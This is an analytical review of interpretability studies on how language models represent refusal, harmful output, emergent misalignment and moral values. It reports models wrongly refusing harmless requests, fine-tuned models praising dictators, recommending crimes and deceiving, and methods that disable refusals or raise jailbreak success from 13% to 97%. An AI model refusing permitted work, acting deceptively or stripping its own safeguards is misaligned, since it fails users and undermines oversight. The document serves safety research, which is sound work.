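Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole families of directions. Given N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, the family consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

Geometrically, this is a cone. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which randomly chosen directions controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) used a faster method and found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in reasoning models too. It is still unclear how the subspaces found by different methods relate.

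Two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. Removing one leaves an activation's score on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new values from the whole activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this standard. Each new one had a weaker effect than those before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once affected refusal more than removing one. They take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms, although they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies.

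A model may also decline requests for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as a person with a body. One category consists of harmless prompts that sound alarming. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

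Even cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 may overstate what the categories share, because all the directions except the one for alarming prompts used the same pool of harmless requests. This alone gives unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5 when a = b, by the formula in the previous section. The shared pool can't explain why the safety categories cluster together, though. Mistaken refusals may be more varied still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for wrongly refused requests than for rightly refused ones, but this could also be because the wrongly refused requests covered more varied topics.

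### How many directions can act as one control

When Joad and colleagues steered models along each of the 11 directions, the directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of those it should answer. Any strong enough push could make a model refuse almost everything, but both rates also rose together at lower strengths. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect than the others, but it also raised either both rates or neither.

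Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the later layers decide whether to refuse by reading a single direction w, and the model refuses when w · x is above some threshold. Steering by α along any direction u gives

w · (x + αu) = w · x + α(w · u)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so steering raises every request's score by the same amount. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The choice of u affects how quickly the scores rise, but not the order in which requests cross the threshold.

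In the toy model from the first section, let w be (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 3.9. The firework question scores 3.4 and the Minecraft question 2.2. Steering along (1, 0) makes the model refuse the firework question once α passes 0.83 and the Minecraft question once it passes 2.83. Steering along (0, 1) makes the model refuse them in the same order, at 0.63 and 2.13. The two directions are perpendicular, yet they give the same tradeoff between refusals and wrong refusals.

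Such a model can also have cones. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with w, and adding any combination of them without negative weights then raises w · x. So a five-dimensional cone doesn't show that the model has five ways of deciding to refuse. The directions that came close to passing the independence test are better evidence of complexity, but they could be separate inputs to one decision.

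The part of u that is perpendicular to w has no effect on whether this simple model refuses, but in a real model it can affect the refusal's content. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced emphatic statements that the model isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Other directions produced moral judgements or safety warnings.

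When steering, researchers can compensate for a poorly matched direction by adding more of it, but they can't do this when removing a direction. Suppose each of the 11 directions has length 1 and combines a common part s with a part of its own, and any two have a cosine of 0.5. Each then has a cosine of 0.71 with s, which is enough for steering. But if an activation lies along s, removing one of these directions leaves half of the activation's component along s. Removing the average of all 11, which has a cosine of 0.96 with s, leaves only 8%.

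This roughly matches what Joad and colleagues measured on requests of mixed types that the models had refused. In Gemma, removing the best single-category direction ended 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from all categories together ended 81%. The figures were 39% and 70% in Llama, and 74% and 87% in Qwen.

The common part could partly reflect the shared pool of harmless requests, but another analysis by Joad and colleagues supports a real common core. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and looked for those active more often in refused requests than in answered ones. A small set of these features recurred across the categories, and many others were specific to one or a few. Steering with the top ten features for a category again raised refusals and wrong refusals together, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

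That core is also active when a request is incomplete or impossible, so it does not represent harmfulness, or at least not only harmfulness. Steering along it can't improve a model's judgement either. In Joad and colleagues' steering test, the original model had refused a quarter of the requests even though they were harmless, and had answered another quarter that it should have refused. If a single score decides refusals, every request in the first group scores higher than every request in the second, so shifting every score by the same amount can't correct both kinds of mistake.

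## Whether different kinds of harmful output share one mechanism

Malware and hate speech require different knowledge, but a model could use some of the same machinery to produce both when it complies with harmful requests. The strongest evidence that it does comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from probes on its activations.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind harmful output by pruning, which means setting weights to zero, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They compare the method to studies of brain injuries, in which neurologists learn how abilities are related by seeing which ones a patient loses and keeps.

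### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues started with about 400 harmful answers from each model, which they obtained by disabling its refusals. They measured how unlikely an answer was by its loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. For each weight w, they computed

score = w · ∂L/∂w

The second factor, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Pruning a weight changes w by −w, to zero, so the loss changes by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, if w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and pruning the weight raises the loss by about 0.01. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

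Many of those weights also help with ordinary language, so the researchers scored every weight again on Alpaca's everyday instructions and spared those that ranked highly there. They pruned what was left, about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

An automated classifier then scored the pruned models' answers from 0 to 1, depending on whether they complied and how specific they were. With refusals disabled, pruning cut the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models by 82 to 95%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But the test requests came from the same collection the researchers had used to find the weights. On a different collection, Llama's score fell only from about 0.67 to 0.35, so pruning weakened its ability to produce harmful answers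 but didn't remove it.

### From one kind of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful output share weights by pruning the weights for one kind and measuring the effect on another. They first removed any examples that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights for malware substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all the other pairs gave similar results. The weights for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, while the weights for harmful categories had almost no overlap with those for trivia.

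The pruning result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the near-parallel directions of the 55 harm probes, because pruning changes what the model can do. But the shared weights may not necessarily represent harm. The model would normally refuse to give any of the answers used to find them, so they may support answering forbidden requests of any kind.

Factual knowledge was much harder to isolate. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights for trivia, harmful answers and factual accuracy deteriorated at roughly the same rate, so the method can't cleanly remove every ability. But factual recall is an unusually demanding test, because a model needs it for almost everything, including harmful answers. A narrower ability, such as writing recipes, would be a fairer test of whether harmfulness is unusually easy to separate. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable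 too.

The pruned models could still recognise harm, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal. Llama still identified every harmful request, and Qwen 2.5 14B identified 90% of them. However, Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The models' explanations of why a request was harmful also got worse, falling on a five-point quality scale from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. Pruning hadn't erased the information the models needed to give harmful answers, since a little further training on harmful examples largely restored those answers.

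Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. When they set all the other weights to zero, the model stops working altogether. The weights also aren't in one place. The researchers couldn't reproduce the full effect in any of the three models by pruning a single stretch covering a quarter of the layers.

### What alignment training contributes

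The separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seems to depend on alignment training, the later stages in which a model learns to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues pruned Olmo 3 7B at six points in its training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers they achieved without lowering the model's trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

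| After this stage | Refusals in place | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47% | not tested |
| Further training on selected text | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long documents | 78% | not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After the model learned from example answers, pruning worked mostly by making it refuse more, so the effect shrank once the researchers disabled refusals. After preference training, pruning impaired the harmful answers themselves. Mistral 7B Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the earlier stage. Pruning reduced its harmful output by 40% with refusals disabled.

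This is suggestive, but the later versions of Olmo also had more training of every kind. Size also matters, since harmful and ordinary abilities were inseparable in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters despite its alignment training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes refusals.

If refusal training does produce the separation, it may also produce the shared mechanism. A model that learns to refuse both hate speech and malware could come to treat them as one category because it gives both the same response, whether or not it has a general concept of harm.

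A side effect of pruning fits this explanation. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless financial questions, up from 2%. Qwen 2.5 14B still answered nearly all of them, but apologised first in 73% of cases. Removing weights devoted to harm alone shouldn't change how a model responds to harmless financial questions, so the pruned weights may be tied to the subjects it has learned to refuse.

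The Olmo results measure how separate harmful output is from ordinary abilities, but not whether different harms share a mechanism. The tests of whether pruning for malware reduces hate speech used models that had already had alignment training. Repeating them on models without that training would help settle where the shared mechanism comes from. If pruning for malware also reduced hate speech in those models, alignment training must have isolated a mechanism that already existed. If it didn't, the training probably created the shared mechanism.

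### When training on one fault spreads to others

Fine-tuning can also test whether different faults are connected. If they are separate, training a model on one should not change the others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such responses made up 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. Researchers call this spread from one fault to others emergent misalignment.

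Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and picked out the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

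Refusal training can't explain why these faults are connected, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after the same fine-tuning.

Orgad and colleagues found shared weights behind emergent misalignment too. They pruned weights associated with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then fine-tuned the model on such advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but its misalignment spread less to other subjects. In most cases, pruning reduced this spread even when the weights came from one subject and the fine-tuning data from another.

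The weights behind emergent misalignment are mostly not the weights behind harmful answers. The conference abstract *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* argues that the compact set of harm weights explains emergent misalignment, because training that engages these weights in one area affects all of them. But in the full results, pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the weights for emergent misalignment did. Answering harmful requests and volunteering malicious advice therefore seem to be different problems, each with its own shared mechanism.

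### A shared character

The faults in emergent misalignment may go together because the same sort of person would have them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters more likely to give it, and the rest of their behaviour follows. The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. On this account, the model connects insecure code with praise for dictators much as people might connect cheating with cruelty, and the trait these outputs share is closer to the "vice" that emerged from ratings of the war film than to harm.

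Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories themselves didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did, perhaps because it trained the model to answer as a villain and not just to produce text about one.

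Nadaf's experiment bears most directly on the idea of a character, because it changes only the speaker. Qwen 2.5 14B processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, the differences in activation gave a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008.

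Nadaf then removed the shared part from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace made no difference. Adding the shared part to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, so the structure existed before the fine-tuning. But removing it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, so the model may have had nothing to generalize from. Orgad and colleagues' pruning is more selective in this respect. Nadaf also studied only one model, after its alignment training, so the experiment doesn't establish where the structure came from.

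The intention behind the training examples also seems to matter. Betley and colleagues found that the same flawed code caused much less misalignment when the prompts presented it as material for a security course, so that the speaker no longer seemed malicious. Nadaf didn't reproduce this difference in the smaller Qwen model, where 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

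### Where the shared direction breaks down

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice develop nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested that claim on a wider range of training data. They extracted the direction from each fine-tuned model and averaged the cosine similarities across layers.

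| Training data | Model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.46 |

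The misalignment direction isn't universal. In an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

Format accounts for some of the differences. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content roughly halved the misalignment that training on it caused. The training set of unpopular tastes is harder to reconcile with a direction for harmfulness. Its opinions, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, hurt nobody, yet its direction and the one for risky financial advice are equally close to the direction for bad medical advice. Harm can't explain that closeness, though an odd or contrary character shared with bad advice could.

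Li and colleagues also reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure each test question's distance from the fine-tuning data. The greater the distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and chose the best layer, so the relationship for single answers is probably weaker. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. These results are evidence against a persona that takes over in every situation, but not against one that appears more readily in situations resembling the training data.

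Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Using activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict which questions the misalignment would affect. This also worked with activations from a model that had only been pretrained, so some of the structure that guides the spread must form before alignment training.

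Other explanations don't require a concept of harm or a character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo's group that training produces a general fault because it is easier to learn than a narrow one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that some results depend on superficial features of the data. In one case, a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good examples differed in length from the bad ones.

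Misaligned models also differ in what they do wrong. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. The usual single misalignment score tracked the overall amount of misalignment well, correlating at 0.84 with the average change across the eight behaviours. But it left unexplained 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles across those behaviours. It accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans and only 28% of the variation in deception.

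Gemma 4 31B became more deceptive but otherwise barely changed. Its deception rate rose from about 70% to about 83%, which is 43% of the possible increase, while no other behaviour rose by more than 7% of its possible increase. In Ministral 3 14B, the most affected model, seven of the behaviours rose by 44 to 73% of the possible increase, but help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose by only 18%.

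These profiles are uncertain because the automated judges agreed only weakly with a human annotator about deception and weapons. Still, if fine-tuning had simply increased one general tendency towards harm, help with weapons should have risen along with the other kinds of harmful output.

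## How moral categories and values are arranged in models

If harmfulness in a model is neither one general tendency nor a set of unrelated ones, its parts may be arranged in a particular pattern. Psychologists have proposed such patterns for human morals and values. Moral foundations theory treats harm as one of several moral concerns, and Shalom Schwartz's theory places values on a circle. Four studies from 2026 compare these patterns with directions inside language models.

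### Five moral foundations in 14 models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing when another student forgets her lines in a play. They then subtracted the average for scenes in which someone merely breaks a convention.

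Yu and colleagues then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. In every base model, each of the five directions separated its own posts from non-moral ones, but only weakly. The typical AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where guessing gives 0.5. Even these figures overstate the separation, because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best, chosen only from layers where the difference had the right sign. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it had the wrong sign at a third of layers.

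Base models already separate the foundations, so instruction training can't have created the distinction. It did change how strongly they are separated, and the effect differed between model families. Separation increased for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, fell for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B, and hardly changed in Llama 3.1 70B.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction and recorded their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. They tried every layer and counted a combination of model and foundation as passing if, at any layer, the matching score rose in a nearly straight line with the strength of steering. Of the 70 combinations, 68 passed. But small changes to an activation tend to have proportional effects whatever their direction, just as a short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight, so a random direction would probably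 also pass at some layer. The count therefore needs a comparison with random directions.

A harder test used a different questionnaire, about Schwartz's values. Steering a model from authority towards care should make it endorse benevolence and concern for everyone more, and tradition and conformity less. Across six such outcomes, 76% of the changes were in the expected direction. Counting models is safer because the outcomes overlap. In ten of the 14 models, at least five of the six outcomes changed as expected, while in the base version of Mistral 7B all six changed in the opposite direction. The models' descriptions of their own politics shifted as expected in only four cases.

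Yu and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction to see what the directions consist of. GPT-5.1 described the features, and people with expertise in moral foundations theory checked the descriptions. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten closest features together affected the model's questionnaire answers more than steering with the whole direction. But many of the features have only a loose connection to morality. One "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one "fairness" feature responds to the strength of evidence in medical studies. Yu and colleagues say that care divides into physical suffering and emotional distress in Llama, but their table lists the feature they cite for distress under organisational management.

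### Whether separate directions support moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues found five moral directions that they could separate and steer in a language model. They see this as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct parts. The model learns from a huge amount of text in which people praise and condemn one another, without being told how to categorize those judgments. If people judged every wrong by its harm, as Schein and Gray believe, one might expect the model to represent all wrongs along a single direction.

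However, the comparison with broken conventions can't show which of the two theories is right. If a model had only one moral direction, for harm, and every kind of moral violation scored higher on it than bad manners did, all five tests on Reddit posts would still succeed.

Separation between one foundation and another is more relevant, and Yu and colleagues measured that too. They report the gap between two sets of scores in standard deviations. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of d corresponds to

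AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between sanctity and authority was 0.82, which gives an AUC of 0.72. The gap between loyalty and authority was 0.07, which gives 0.52, barely better than guessing. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, and in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care. This looks less like five foundations than like three groups, with care and sanctity each standing apart from the rest.

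Finding three groups instead of one would not show that people judge by more than harm. Posts about disgusting behaviour and posts about disobedient employees differ in topic, and a model has to represent the topic of a post even if people judge both by harm. Decoding moral foundations from brain scans raised the same problem. Yu and colleagues warn that the arrangement of the foundations in models isn't a direct test of the theory in people.

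### What the foundations have in common

Matched sentences reduce the risk that a probe detects topic instead of moral content. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 40 pairs of sentences, written by a language model, for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. Each pair has a morally loaded sentence and a neutral one with a similar topic, length and structure. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation on Olmo 2 1B, a small open base model. Before the model was trained, such probes were 51% accurate, which is close to chance, so the matching seems to have worked. Unmatched prompts, by contrast, had been easy to rank even with a nearly random network.

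In the trained model, the average cosine between the directions for two moral foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and formality, the same method gave 0.013. When Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, close to the 0.5 calculated earlier for unrelated kinds of harm that share their harmless examples. As suspected, then, a shared pool can make unrelated directions look alike.

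With a cosine of 0.26, the shared part of each foundation's direction has a length of about 0.51, compared with about 0.97 in the 55 harm probes. Most of each direction is therefore specific to its foundation.

It is less clear what the shared part represents. Reblitz-Richardson stresses that 0.26 is about 20 times 0.013, but almost any figure would give a large ratio because 0.013 is so close to zero. The 0.013 does show that the method doesn't produce similarity by itself. However, there was no reason to expect tense to resemble formality, while all six foundations involve conduct that upsets people. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the shared part could be emotional charge. Six upsetting but morally neutral subjects, such as illness, bereavement and bad luck, would make a fairer comparison.

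The directions show no sign of moral foundations theory's division between concerns that protect individuals, which here include liberty, and concerns that hold groups together. At a middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 for two foundations in the same group and 0.26 for two in different groups. A significance test couldn't have confirmed the division, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the predicted division fitted best. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The averages are more informative than the test because they suggest any effect is small.

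At the same layer, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity were furthest from the others. Yu and colleagues found the same three patterns in other models with other texts. The differences in Reblitz-Richardson's study are only a few hundredths, but the agreement between the two studies suggests that models have a characteristic arrangement of moral concerns, though not the one the theory predicts.

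### Dilemmas

If a model represents moral concerns separately, it might represent a conflict between two of them as a combination. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the direction for a dilemma like this were just a mix of the care and authority directions, it would lie in the plane that contains both. On average, only 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of two uninvolved foundations. In the larger Olmo 2 7B, the figures were 9% and 3%. The two foundations contributed about equally.

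Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, which the model leaves unresolved. A more mundane explanation is that directions computed from different kinds of text seldom point the same way. When Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the six foundation directions in the 7B model from a few scenes written by psychologists, their cosines with the original directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. The two estimates of a foundation direction therefore share at most about 4% of their squared length, the square of the cosine. A dilemma direction in that model shares about as much with each of its two foundations.

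Some of this mismatch must be noise, because the foundations have only five scenes each and the dilemma directions rest on few examples too. The dilemmas also read like short stories, while the other sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the distance between the dilemma and foundation directions to this difference in style.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory makes more exact predictions than moral foundations theory because it specifies how every value relates to every other. Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's choices, such as achievement, tradition or benevolence. The theory arranges them on a circle, with goals that are easy to pursue together side by side and conflicting goals opposite each other. Someone who prizes power tends to prize achievement too, and to care less about universalism (the welfare of all people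 and of nature).

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, so that neighbours are 18 degrees apart. Two values that are k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, should then have a similarity of

T(k) = cos(18° × k)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

To find the directions, they assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one that doesn't. Most of the questions came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. They computed a direction for each value, then subtracted the average of all 20 from each, which removes any common part like the one Reblitz-Richardson measured. Finally, they ranked the 190 pairs of values by the cosine between their directions and again by T, and compared the two rankings.

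In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for differences in means and 0.51 for the best method, which uses sparse autoencoder features. After instruction training, these fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Larger models scored higher, with the correlation for differences in means rising from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. The drop after instruction training was measured in only one model, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that other families could change differently.

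### What a correlation of 0.5 shows

Take two pairs of values at random and ask which pair is more alike. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and have a correlation of r, the model's directions and Schwartz's circle will give the same answer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is 67% for a correlation of 0.51 and 61% for 0.33, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions therefore contain some, but limited, information about the circle.

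Much simpler arrangements can produce similar correlations. Some of the 20 values are varieties of the same broader value, such as "power: dominance" and "power: resources". There are 11 such pairs, and the two values in each pair sit close together on the circle. Suppose a model treated the values within each of these pairs as alike and all other pairs as equally different. Its correlation with the circle would be 0.35, slightly more than the 0.33 measured after instruction training.

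Or suppose a model only distinguished ten neighbouring values on one side of the circle from the ten on the other, roughly self-interested goals from social ones. If it treated values on the same side as alike and values on different sides as opposed, its correlation would be 0.55, higher than any that Abootorabi and colleagues report. Noise would lower both of these figures, as it presumably lowers the measured ones. A correlation of 0.5 thus suggests that the model has captured more than shared names, but it can't show that the values form a circle, because that would also require the order of the values within each half to match.

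The reported p-values, as low as one in ten trillion, overstate the certainty because they treat the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the order of the values and recomputing the correlation would be a fairer test, and the correlation of 0.51 would probably still be significant. The correlation also depends on the set-up: for differences in means in Llama 3.1 8B, Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another.

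### Steering well without the structure

Abootorabi and colleagues' most important finding concerns how a direction is found. Four of their seven methods start from the difference between activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from a training objective that rewards the model for preferring the answer that expresses the value. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers expressing the value, and how well the directions matched the circle.

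| Method | Qwen 3.5 9B: gain | Qwen: correlation | Llama 3.1 8B: gain | Llama: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| Sparse features | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| Rotation towards the difference | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer, a curved path | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| OPT | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
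| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

In Qwen, OPT steers as well as rotation does, but its directions barely reflect the circle. In Llama, three of the activation-based methods steer far better than the rest, so the claim of equal performance doesn't generally hold there. ODESteer and OPT are still a fair comparison, because their gains are similar and their correlations very different.

As with refusal, a steering vector works if it has a large enough component along whichever direction determines the model's choice, and the rest of it can point almost anywhere. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the value it is named after. Twenty such vectors may form no pattern even if the model represents the values in an orderly way, so a disorderly set doesn't show that the model lacks the concepts. A difference in means is more constrained because it has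 to reflect how the two sets of texts differ. Computed this way, the directions for tradition and conformity will be alike if texts about tradition resemble texts about conformity.

An optimised vector could also have an arbitrary part that changes with each training run. Training each vector twice and measuring the angle between the two results would show how much of the missing structure is due to this arbitrary part.

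The side effects of steering also depended on the method. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With activation-based directions, neighbouring values tended to gain and distant ones to lose. With the other three methods, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama. They conclude that directions which match the circle have more predictable side effects. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with one measure of orderly side effects. But the steering gain correlated at 0.78 with the same measure, so some of the disorder may come from weak steering.

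### Values a model has and values it is told to have

A model can express a value because its training inclined it to, or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call these cases intrinsic and prompted, and compute a separate direction for each. They gave instruction-trained models about 26,000 questions from real users, once without a system prompt and once with one such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. To get each direction, they subtracted the average activation for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. They repeated this for ten Schwartz values.

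The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value partly overlapped. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering along the intrinsic directions raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.7 points on a six-point scale, and steering along the prompted ones raised them by 2.2. When Han and colleagues removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, the gains fell to 0.5 and 1.6. So prompting adds something that affects the model's answers independently of the intrinsic direction.

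Han and colleagues then looked for the circle in what each pair of vectors shares and in how the two differ. For two vectors of equal length, the shared part lies along their sum and the contrast along their difference. Only the ten shared parts formed a rough circle. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among them, which is some evidence that they form a circle rather than simply dividing into two sides.

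The fit to the theory is harder to judge. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, R² was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. If this compares four group averages with four points on a circle, the result is weak. The procedure can rotate, reflect and rescale the points, so four random points would score about 0.5 on average. The fit for all ten values is more convincing because it was significantly better than for random arrangements.

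Prompting shifts the direction for every value in a similar way. The differences between prompted and intrinsic directions had an average cosine of 0.48 with one another, and Han and colleagues link their shared component to following instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests with system prompts that encouraged them to comply. Adding the shared component raised the success rate of these attacks on AdvBench from 13% to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B.

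The way the examples were collected may explain this. If a system prompt tells a model to value benevolence and its answer doesn't express benevolence, the model has usually ignored the prompt. Subtracting those answers from the benevolent ones therefore gives one direction that combines obedience and benevolence. A developer who steered a model along that direction to make it kinder might also make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

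### How much the texts and labels build in

Researchers choose the texts and labels from which they compute directions, so some of the structure they find could come from those choices. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write most of their scenes. Their instructions for scenes of emotional harm ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups, which separates care from authority and loyalty by design. Reddit users wrote the test posts, but the researchers kept only posts that annotators had confidently given a single label, which removes cases where moral concerns overlap.

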